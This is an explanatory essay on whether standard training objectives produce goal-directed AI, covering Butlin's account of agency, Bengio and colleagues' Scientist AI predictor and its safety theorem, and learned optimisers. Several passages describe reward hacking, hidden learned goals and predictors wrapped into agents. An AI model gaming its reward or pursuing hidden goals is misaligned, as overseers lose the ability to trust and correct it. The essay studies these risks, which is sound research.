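# Whether standard machine learning training objectives produce or discourage autonomous goal-directed behaviour

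## Training objectives, evaluation, and what counts as a goal

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data or experience instead of following rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the program's parameters, a large set of numbers, in small steps to raise or lower a measured quantity called the training objective. An objective to be lowered is usually called a loss. Many systems learn by matching labels or predicting data, while others learn by acting and collecting reward. Researchers disagree about whether either kind of training makes a system pursue goals of its own. The answer matters for safety because a system that steers events towards ends nobody chose is harder to control than one that answers a question and stops. It also matters for research policy because the objectives and tests a field adopts influence which systems its members build.

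### Learning from labels

Classification is the simplest case. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes how it learned. The network receives an image and outputs a probability for every category; the training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the network so that this label becomes more probable. The standard loss for such a task is the cross-entropy, which for a single example is

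loss = −ln p(correct label | input)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 it would be 2.30, and at 1 it would be zero. Training lowers the average of this number over all the examples. The formula has no term for what anyone does with the label afterwards.

Classification is a form of supervised learning, which covers all training on inputs paired with correct outputs. Supervised learning usually relies on the assumption that examples are "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.). Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021) explain in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal for certifying machine learning products, that this means one unchanging real-world process generates the examples, each statistically independent of the others. Under this assumption, the system's answer to one picture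 does not affect which picture comes next.

The same assumption justifies the usual way of evaluating a model. Developers set aside part of the data as a test set, which Winter and colleagues say they should not even see while building the model. The model's score on this set estimates its performance on future inputs, but the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption. For example, a traffic forecasting model trained on last year's records had no effect on those records, but once drivers change routes in response to its forecasts, the forecasts affect the traffic it has to predict.

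A benchmark is a test set shared by a whole field. It has fixed tasks and a scoring rule, so different groups can compare their systems on it. One well-known benchmark, MMLU, consists of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that the leading models score above 90% on it. The report also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that systems often do well in controlled tests and worse in real conditions. This is partly due to contamination, which occurs when test questions get into the training data and the test set is no longer unseen. Benchmarks also affect what counts as success, which on an exam benchmark is a high proportion of right answers, each marked separately.

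### Predicting the next token

Language models begin with a closely related task. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods for large language models, write the objective as the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens that actually occur. With the sign reversed so that it becomes a loss, this is

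loss = −[ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + ln P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Each term is again the cross-entropy, with the true next token in place of the label. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.25 incurs a loss of 1.39 on it, the same as if it had divided its probability evenly among four candidates. Developers can train on so much text because it already contains each next token, so nobody has to label it.

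Success here means close agreement with the text as written. If the source contains a false statement, giving that statement a high probability lowers the loss. The model's prediction does not affect the rest of the passage, because the training program discards it, reveals the true token and moves on. When people use the model to write, however, the program picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, so every output becomes part of the next input. Butlin stresses this difference because it is easy to assume that the model's outputs also shape its later inputs during training.

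### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning nobody tells the system which output was correct. At each step it observes a state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, together with the next state, which may depend on what it just did. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. The objective is the expected value of the return, which adds up the rewards over a run of interaction called an episode:

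G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one action gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the next action gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An alternative that gives a reward of 5 immediately and nothing later has a return of 5. The objective therefore favours the first action, entirely because of the later reward it makes possible.

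A system that sees only immediate rewards needs some way of finding this out. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves that estimate in the direction of the error

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the new state and a′ the best action there. In the example, suppose that all estimates start at zero and that the system has already learned that the second action is worth 10. The next time it takes the first action the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the estimate for the first action goes up although that action has never earned anything itself. Over many episodes credit travels backwards along the chain of actions. A system called DQN learned Atari games this way, with the pixels on the screen as its state and the changes in the game score as its reward.

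Butlin uses the term instrumental behaviour for outputs that a system produces because they contribute to good performance over the episode, for instance by making later rewards possible. Some reinforcement learning problems do not require such behaviour. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, the system learns which of several levers gives the most reward, but pulling a lever does not change the situation it faces next.

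### How a current language model combines the three

Today's language models are trained on several of these objectives in turn. Pre-training on next-token prediction comes first and produces what developers call a base model. Post-training follows, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with chosen answers. The loss is the same as in next-token prediction, except that it covers only the tokens of the answer, given the prompt. The model learns to produce the kind of answer its developers chose.

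Reinforcement learning then trains the model on text it generates itself. Yang and colleagues treat the prompt plus the answer so far as the state, the next token as the action, and one complete response as the episode. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the model receives a single score. Because responses have a finite length, developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, so that the final reward counts in full for every token.

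The score can come from several sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher. In mathematics and programming, a simple check can be enough, such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model, Mellum 2, whose post-training ended with reinforcement learning on prompts that all had an automatic correctness check. Its developers avoided a reward model because noise in the scores could have overwhelmed the training signal.

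Imitation and reward are less distinct mathematically than this description suggests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning on a given answer has the same average effect on the parameters as an unusual form of reinforcement learning. The model generates its own answers and receives a reward only when it reproduces the given answer exactly. The reward is one divided by the probability it had assigned to that answer (a reward of 4 for a probability of 0.25). Imitation can therefore be described as reward-seeking, but the score still depends on agreement with a text fixed in advance, whereas a reward for passing tests or pleasing a reader leaves open how the model gets there. For the question of goals, what the score depends on matters more than which type of algorithm is used.

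*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2026) reports that frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between pre-training and post-training. The NVIDIA team's own midtraining uses hundreds of billions of tokens from software repositories, proposed code changes and build logs, with a small share of "agentic traces", which are records of AI agents at work. A model may therefore have seen many examples of goal-directed work before it receives any reward, which makes it harder to attribute its later behaviour to the reward.

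In the last step, which involves no training, developers put the model inside a larger program. This program is called a scaffold if it calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory or a task loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Current commercial AI agents are usually models with scaffolds, working towards goals that users have typed in.

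### Three things called a goal

The word "goal" can refer to what the designer wants, what training scores, or what the trained system pursues, and in much of the literature readers have to infer the intended sense from context. The designers of a model that learns to write software, for example, want programs that work, while the training procedure scores whether the code passes a set of tests. Neither the designers' intentions nor the scoring rule settles what the finished model pursues, if it pursues anything. It might produce the kind of code that passed before, without regard to consequences. Or it might choose its outputs for their effect on the test result, in which case passing the tests without solving the problem would serve equally well.

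A system can score well without doing what its designer intended. This is called reward hacking, which Yang and colleagues describe as exploiting unintended shortcuts that the specified reward allows. Reward hacking does not by itself show that the system has a goal, because training can reinforce a shortcut as a mere habit.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a way to build a predictor without goals. They use the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour in a trained system that its designers never specified. They think that imitating human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, and that human feedback makes the problem worse because it rewards outputs for their effect on the person judging them. They also distinguish predicting what an agent will do, including its plans and lies, from choosing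 predictions in order to bring something about. The two are easy to confuse in language models. A model that continues a story with a cunning remark by the villain, for example, appears to have done only the first.

A system can also have a function without having a goal. Butlin gives the example of a heart. It can work well or badly because its function is to pump blood, but nobody considers it an agent. He holds that the same is true of AlexNet, a claim discussed in the next section as part of the dispute over supervised systems.

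### Pursuing a goal, choosing one, and working unsupervised

Here, goal-directed behaviour means choosing outputs because of the later outcomes they bring about, and adjusting when circumstances change. In practice, judging whether a system has a goal depends largely on the second condition. A robot that always turns left at the third door may look purposeful, but the evidence for a goal is much stronger if it finds another way to the same room when someone locks that door. Some researchers look for evidence in this sort of behaviour and others in a model's internal states, but *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither approach measures goal-directedness objectively. The later comparisons of language models include attempts to quantify it.

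Autonomy is a different property, and authors define it differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it in six levels, from a system that can act only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates to one that performs all tasks without oversight. They grade the complexity of a system's goals on a separate scale, and only at the top of that scale does a system generate its own goal structures without limit. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead treats the choice of goals as a kind of autonomy. It defines weak autonomy as the ability to select means to an externally defined goal, and strong autonomy as the ability to set one's own goals and values. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across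 Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus and includes both freedom from outside control and the self-generation of goals in its definition.

A claim that a system is "autonomous" may mean that nobody is watching it or that nobody set its task. Unless otherwise noted, "autonomy" below means the degree to which a system acts without step-by-step direction, not the stronger sense in which it sets its own goals.

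Simple cases show that a system can have some of these properties without the others. A script that deletes old files every night runs without supervision but does not pursue a goal. A Go program trained with a reward for winning selects moves for their later effect on the game, but its designers chose the game and it has no way to prefer another. A coding agent told to repair a fault may work alone for hours and set itself intermediate tasks that no user mentioned, such as finding out which test fails. Those subgoals are its own only in a limited sense, since they serve the repair and lapse when it is done. The worrying case is a system whose final aim came from neither its designers nor its users, and competent work on an assigned task is not evidence that a system has such an aim.

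### What the evidence has to answer

Whether standard training produces goal-directed systems is really three questions, and an answer to one can leave the others open.

One can mostly tell whether an objective rewards steering later events by reading the formula together with the training set-up. It depends on whether an output can affect later inputs during training and whether the score takes account of those effects. The return in reinforcement learning does so whenever actions change the state, but the loss on a fixed text does not.

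A low loss or a high return measures how well a system scored, but doesn't show what internal process produced the score. Two systems with the same training record may behave differently in a situation that training never covered. Formal arguments can show what is possible, but researchers have to examine trained systems to find out whether training actually produces goal-directed ones.

A predictor run in a loop can act like an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that the same underlying model can have a very different agentic profile depending on its environment and on the tools and permissions built around it. If a base model inside a scaffold books a flight, the system has steered towards an outcome, whatever the pre-training objective rewarded. One then has to ask how much of that steering comes from the model and how much from the loop and the user's instruction.

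## Arguments that prediction and classification do not train a system to pursue goals

A training program scores a classifier or a language model by comparing each output with a correct answer, and nothing that happens later changes that score. Several authors conclude that such training does not select for goals, though they differ on which kinds of training do. Butlin asks what makes a system an agent, while Bengio and colleagues ask how to build a predictor that is unlikely to acquire goals even by accident.

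### Why an image classifier is not an agent

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. For Dretske, an output counts as an action if the system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings, learns to produce the output when it is in that state, and learns this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets these conditions. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and pecking in that state brings palatable food, so a connection forms between the state and the pecking. Dretske required learning because a thermostat would otherwise count as an agent. It has an internal state that tracks the cold and turns on the heating, but its makers built in that connection.

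AlexNet also meets Dretske's conditions for being an agent. After some training, a particular pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. The pattern leads the network to give the label "panda" a high probability, and training preserves this connection because the pattern usually appears when the picture does show a panda. Butlin counts this against Dretske's theory because he judges that AlexNet sorts images without pursuing anything. He does not prove this. Someone willing to call AlexNet a very simple agent would need a further reason to reconsider, and Butlin offers one based on a difference in how systems learn.

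He calls his amended theory the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function is to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. AlexNet fails because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin thinks it would fail even if there were an effect, since the calculation that adjusts the network compares the current output with the current label and contains nothing about the next input. (Experiments with small models, described later, show that an outer loop of training can complicate this.)

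### How Q-learning gives value to a worthless step

Q-learning does use information about the next input. Suppose, for example, that a system playing a game can either take a coin, which is worth 1 and ends the episode, or open a door, which is worth nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update moves an estimate by half of the error.

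The first time the system opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the estimate for the door stays at 0. The system then takes the treasure, with an error of 10, and the estimate for that action rises to 5. On the second visit, opening the door leads to a room that the system already values at 5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the door is now the better choice although opening it has never earned a reward. Further episodes widen the gap:

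| Episode | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for taking the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The estimates approach 9 and 10, but only if the system opens the door at least twice. If it took the coin first, its estimates would be 0.5 for the coin and 0 for the door, and a system that always chose the highest estimate would keep taking coins. Reinforcement learning systems therefore usually choose some actions at random during training.

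Butlin regards opening the door as instrumental behaviour because the system learned to do it for what an open door makes possible. A classifier trained to label the same scene "door" might give the same output, but only because that was the label it was trained on.

### Bandits, planners and base language models

The sensitivity that Butlin requires can take several forms. The R-Max algorithm learns tables of which state and reward follow each action, then uses them to calculate several steps ahead. Monte Carlo control averages, over many episodes, the total reward that followed each action. It does not record which states the action led to, but the average depends on them. Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents. He excludes planners that search a model written by their programmer, because they have learned nothing, and systems that solve bandit problems, because their outputs do not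 affect later inputs.

Butlin holds that base language models such as GPT-3 are not agents either, for the same reason as AlexNet. The text is fixed during training, so a model cannot learn to choose one word in order to make later words easier to predict. A base model might learn to do something like beam search, which some translation systems use to compare many possible sentences before committing to one, but Butlin holds that this would not be agency if it served only to predict the next word. He does think that prediction provides part of what agency requires. A chatbot that could foresee how a user would respond to each possible remark would still need a way to evaluate the resulting conversations and choose between them, and then it could act instrumentally.

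The theory is harder to apply to a language model after reinforcement learning. If every token is an action, as Yang and colleagues describe it, each token changes the state for the next, and the model qualifies as an agent. But Butlin treats a whole sentence as the output of a translation system that uses beam search. If a chatbot's whole response is likewise one output, training it on single prompts is a bandit problem, in which the model produces one output, receives one reward, and the episode ends. In the simplest reinforcement learning methods, with one score at the end and no discounting, the parameter updates are identical under both descriptions. Whether the trained model is an agent would then depend on what counts as one output. This ambiguity disappears if the model uses tools or converses over several turns during training, because it then receives outside input between its outputs.

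### Identical behaviour with a different history

Suppose engineers record what a reinforcement learning system does in every state and train a second system, by supervised learning, to reproduce those actions exactly. Butlin says that only the original is an agent, and that it remains one even if its developers freeze it so that it can no longer learn. His reason is that sensitivity to consequences shaped the original's learning but affected the copy only through the training data. He accepts the odd implication that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first because it would have no history of learning.

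Butlin wants a system's goals to depend on its history, much as biologists commonly trace an organ's function to natural selection. He also points out that neither AlexNet nor the Atari-playing system DQN does much reasoning when it makes a choice, so the two would be hard to distinguish by their present reasoning alone.

The distinction matters much less for assessing risk, however, because identical behaviour does the same harm whether or not the system is an agent. If a trading program has learned through reinforcement learning to spread false rumours before it buys, an exact copy will spread the same rumours at the same moments, and other traders will lose the same money. How a system was trained is still useful evidence about its behaviour. A copy usually matches the original only in situations like those in its training data, and an original that is still learning may find a new trick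 when an old one stops working. But these are differences in what the systems do or will do, and one can test for them directly.

Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to capture the distinction between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals, which is close to the distinction that matters when circumstances change. His argument is strong as an account of what each kind of training selects for, but much weaker as a prediction of what a trained system will do, particularly when the training data record an agent's choices.

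### How much room an objective leaves

Some contributors to online AI safety forums argue that agency is a matter of degree. Almost any system can be described as maximising something, including a base model that "maximises" the accuracy of its predictions. In their view, a system looks more like an agent the more steps it takes only for the sake of something later. A system that earns a reward after thousands of moves must learn a policy made up almost entirely of such steps, whereas a model scored after every token has no intermediate steps to take outside its own computation.

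The loss on each token also leaves little freedom in the output. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "mat" 60% of the time and "floor" 40% of the time. If the model gives "mat" the probability q, its average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

If an outcome occurs 60% of the time and a model assigns it probability q, the model's expected cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.67, when q is exactly 0.6. Raising q to 0.9 to serve some other purpose would increase the loss to 0.98, and training would push q back towards 0.6. By contrast, a reward for code that passes its tests after fifty steps of work puts almost no constraint on which steps the system takes.

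Training on prediction would leave much more room for goal-directed behaviour if the task were set up differently. For example, the system could be given a long task in which it must search a building for clues and persuade guards to let it pass before making its prediction, with a penalty for failing to deliver one. The final score might still measure accuracy, but most of the learned behaviour would be instrumental.

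A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 forum post presenting an earlier version of Yoshua Bengio's proposal, similarly suggested that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes, the longer it measures them, the tighter the feedback between the system and the world, and the more of the world lies between the system and the outcome. A system trained on a company's share price, acting many times a second over several years, would be at one extreme. The current reinforcement learning of language models is many steps below that, and objectives that depend only on a system's own outputs are at the bottom.

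Another commenter, raymond d, objected that this kind of distinction is less sharp than it looks. One could easily train a classifier to grade chess moves by quality, and it would become a chess-playing agent as soon as someone relabelled its outputs as moves. Its loss is as tight as AlexNet's, but the labels bring in instrumental reasoning, because a good move is one that helps to win the game later. The example resembles Butlin's supervised copy, and he could again deny that the classifier is an agent, though it would still beat an opponent. A tight objective therefore prevents a system from adding purposes to its outputs during training, at least on the kinds of input the training data cover, but it does not remove purposes already present in the answers the system learns to give.

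### A predictor trained on what is true

Bengio and colleagues accept much of this objection because they worry that models may pick up human drives from human text (see the next section). Their design, the Scientist AI, therefore changes both what the model predicts and how it learns. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises the change as replacing the question "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?" The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability that it is true.

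The target for these probabilities is a Bayesian posterior, which is what a set of initial probabilities becomes after one takes the evidence into account:

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that equals zero when the Predictor matches the posterior Pₙ on every question and is positive otherwise. They call the posterior honest because it depends only on the prior P₀ and the dataset Dₙ of n observations, with no separate policy for what to report. The posterior can still be wrong if the data are poor.

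Before training, a process called contextualisation rewrites the data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X". Most text becomes a record that a source made a claim at a particular time. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are entered as facts. The truth of X becomes a hidden variable that the Predictor has to estimate, and whenever the data contain a claim of X, X itself must be among the possible explanations for the claim.

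Suppose X is "this compound lowers blood pressure", with a prior probability of 0.2, and a certain kind of journal would publish the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. Once one such journal has published the claim, it is certain that the claim was published, but the probability of X is only 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. An independent report from a second such journal would raise it to about 0.69. If the second journal had copied the first, the probability would stay at 0.43, which is one reason to record sources and dates. A model trained only to continue the journals' text would learn to repeat the claim.

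In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues define goal-directedness more broadly than Butlin does. For them, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained with the ordinary log-likelihood loss has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does. In the example above, doubling the weight on "mat" would move the best value of q from 0.6 to 0.75, so the model would favour "mat" more than the evidence supports. Butlin would still not call this model an agent, because it has not learned to bring anything about. The two definitions give the same result for ordinary classifiers and base models, but not for this weighted classifier.

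### Consequence invariance

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please rewards influence. Rewriting the data does not prevent this, so Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training selects a Predictor because of how its deployed answers affect the world. This requirement covers the objective, the rule for updating the parameters and the choice of which saved version to release.

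The last of these is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer releases two versions of a system that forecasts bank runs. One version issues alarming forecasts, customers withdraw their money in response, and the forecasts come true. If the developer keeps whichever version was more accurate after release, the developer has selected a forecaster for causing bank runs, although the score measured only accuracy. The requirement forbids this kind of selection. Developers may still train the Predictor to answer questions about the effects of its own answers, and may add later observations to the data for a new training run.

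Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition, based on symmetry. Take any relabelling σ of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y on condition x. If two futures are alike as far as the prior and the past are concerned, the Predictor cannot favour one of them.

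In their example, a counter moves up or down by 1 at each step. The probability of an upward move equals the Predictor's published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range is accurate. If accuracy were the only requirement, the Predictor could therefore steer the counter towards any value. But swapping up and down is one of the permitted relabellings, and the forecasts must respect it. If the Predictor forecasts an upward move with probability 0.7 when the counter is at 3, it must forecast one with probability 0.3 at −3. Steering the counter towards 5 would require a forecast above 0.5 at both 3 and −3, which the symmetry rules out.

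Bengio and colleagues point out that this protection is incomplete. Forecasts of 0.3 at 3 and 0.7 at −3, for example, satisfy the symmetry but still steer the counter towards 0. They add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, which they do not analyse. They impose the symmetry on the training process rather than on each Predictor along the way, because a randomly initialised network would almost certainly violate it. They do not settle exactly how the mathematical definition relates to the plain ban on selecting for consequences.

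### What the safety theorem bounds

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no agenda of its own, but real training does not produce an exact match. Bengio and colleagues ask how likely an imperfect Predictor is to be dangerous.

In this argument, designers choose a harmful event H, and a guardrail withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would raise the log-odds of H too much. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% is an increase of about 0.70.) A Predictor is defined as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. This comparison uses probabilities from the honest posterior. Since the guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, a dangerous Predictor must underestimate harm when it matters, and for a complicated harm it must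 do so repeatedly.

They then sort all possible Predictors into loss bands, which are groups with nearly the same value of the training objective. Two quantities describe the danger within the bands. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the parameters are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction of a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

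P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof starts with a single band. Training multiplies the probability of danger there by at most C_bad, and that probability was at most R_shell before training, so afterwards it is at most C_bad × R_shell. Since this limit holds in every band, it also holds for the average over the bands. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

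The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite and that training never reaches Predictors that were impossible at the start. How useful it is depends on how small the two quantities are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Consequence invariance is a reason to expect a small C_bad. If no training signal refers to consequences, training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happens to correlate with something else that affects the updates, such as the size of the gradients.

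For R_shell they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, which would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. The true fraction could be much higher. A Predictor that had learned to underrate slow emotional harm would make most of those errors for that one reason, so if 1% of Predictors in the band had that flaw, the relevant fraction would be close to 1%. They allow for this in the technical appendix, where they note that the estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie along directions that the loss barely penalises.

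The argument is least secure in the low-loss bands. A random network is very unlikely to contain a coherent plan, but it is also very unlikely to predict well, so intuitions about random networks are a poor guide to useful systems. The argument needs dangerous Predictors to be rare among those that already predict well. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need this stronger claim and offer structural arguments for it, but no proof. They also propose a test in which researchers would search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test could not establish it even if it found none.

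A simpler result does not need the assumption about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and using it behind the guardrail then becomes as safe as using the posterior there. This result needs a separate assumption that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, since many individually acceptable answers might add up to a serious harm. It also does not show that the Predictors produced before training reaches that limit are safe.

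LawZero (2026), the nonprofit where Bengio leads the research, describes the result in its press release as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. The theorem limits how often Predictors are dangerous at a given level of loss. It does not show that developers can reach a competitive loss in this way, and the paper's arguments about accuracy mostly concern what happens with enough data and computation.

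### Objections that Bengio and colleagues answer

One objection is that a capable system trained to predict accurately might learn to change the world so that its predictions come true. Bengio and colleagues reply that training on fixed data does not reward such influence, for the same reason that a base model cannot improve its score by altering the text. This is a good answer to the claim that training rewards influence, but training might also produce a learned optimiser, a model that internally pursues some standard of its own, without ever rewarding that pursuit. Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound holds whatever causes the errors, since any hidden goal must still produce a rare, coordinated pattern of false estimates. This answer depends on the claim that such patterns are rare among competent Predictors.

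Self-fulfilling forecasts raise a further problem. Suppose a bank is safe if the published probability of a run is 5%, but customers panic if it is 90%. Either forecast would prove correct if published, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. The proposed Predictor would answer hypothetical questions, giving the probability of a run if it published 5% and if it published 90%. A separate program would then choose which forecast to release, and so which outcome to bring about, using criteria that people can inspect, such as the lower risk of harm. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, ensuring that a model answers such hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem.

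Critics may also doubt that the Predictor's answers will reveal everything it has learned, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In the proposed design, an Explainer suggests explanations in ordinary language, and the Predictor assigns a probability to each. An explanation that does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which the objective penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem because some internal representations may not be expressible in language. raymond d had raised a related concern about the earlier proposal, that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and a very capable system could choose among them without anyone noticing. A unique posterior removes this choice only if the system reaches the exact optimum.

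The method for separating claims from facts, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation, is also less developed than the mathematics around it. They list its requirements but give no completed algorithm. Outside mathematics and the sciences, almost all the available text would consist of claims, so the Predictor would rarely train on plain facts of the kind users will ask about. They reply that one fact often explains many claims by different people, which should teach the model to use factual statements properly, but they treat this as an assumption to test experimentally.

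The theorem also defines danger using the posterior's own probabilities. If the data contain too little about some hazard, the posterior may give it a low probability, and a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will fail to block the hazard. The theorem does not count this as danger. Bengio and colleagues exclude such mistakes from their claims, along with deliberate misuse and data that someone has selected to steer the result.

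### Adding agency outside the predictor

One objection is that useful AI systems have to run experiments, search for information and use tools, so agents would outcompete a system without goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scaffold can do these things, using code and criteria that people can audit, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. The scaffold might also call an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check its proposals. They say that the overall system may then be an agent even if the Predictor is not, and that their theorem does not cover the safety of such systems. Training the Predictor itself on the real-world results of its tool use would bring back the feedback that the design is meant to exclude.

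*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to install a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the likely consequences. It treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that someone could turn the predictor into an agent without further training, simply by asking it what one should do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public access for this reason. They would also block questions about how agents behave, because a user could seek instructions by asking what an expert chemist would do in their position.

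## Arguments that goals can arise under any objective

Training might produce a system with goals even if the objective never rewards having them, as long as goal-directed computation improves performance on the assigned task or at least doesn't reduce it. Most arguments for this possibility are stronger for reinforcement learning than for prediction.

### Models that search internally

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well by a standard represented inside it. The training procedure is an optimiser because it searches for good parameters. The model it produces may sometimes be one too, and they call such a model a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. A system can produce good results without being an optimiser.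 A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did all the searching for a suitable shape. Hubinger and colleagues think image classifiers are generally not optimisers either.

Their main argument for expecting learned optimisers concerns variety. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Suppose a training run can supply P bits in total and has to prepare a system for N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can tune a separate habit for every situation, but then it must divide its bits among all N. Or it can build a system that performs x bits of search for itself whenever it meets a situation. Building such a system costs f(x) bits, but the search is then available in full everywhere. The best choice of x maximises

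(P − f(x)) / N + x

To see the effect, let P be 10,000 and suppose, purely for illustration, that f(x) = x²:

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Tuning per situation | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With ten situations, search adds almost nothing. With 200, it does all the work and doubles the total.

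Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with questionable assumptions. For classification, the most doubtful assumption is that each situation needs its own policy. Photographs of cats differ in almost every pixel, yet the same detectors for ears and whiskers work on most of them, so N is effectively small and the toy model predicts little search. The argument fits chess better. Strong chess programs combine learned judgements with a tree search that programmers wrote, and a network trained to play equally well without that search might have to learn something similar.

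A bias towards simplicity in training also favours search. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, whereas a general procedure for solving any maze is short, so training biased towards short descriptions might produce the general procedure from only one maze. Pressure to answer quickly instead favours answers prepared in advance. Gradient descent may also fail to produce a search procedure, because it changes a network in small steps and half of a search procedure may not improve performance. Memory makes search easier by letting a system store intermediate results, and a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers has this kind of memory.

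A learned optimiser may judge its options by a standard that differs from the training objective, because no programmer writes that standard. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent would competently walk to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, though only as an analogy. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

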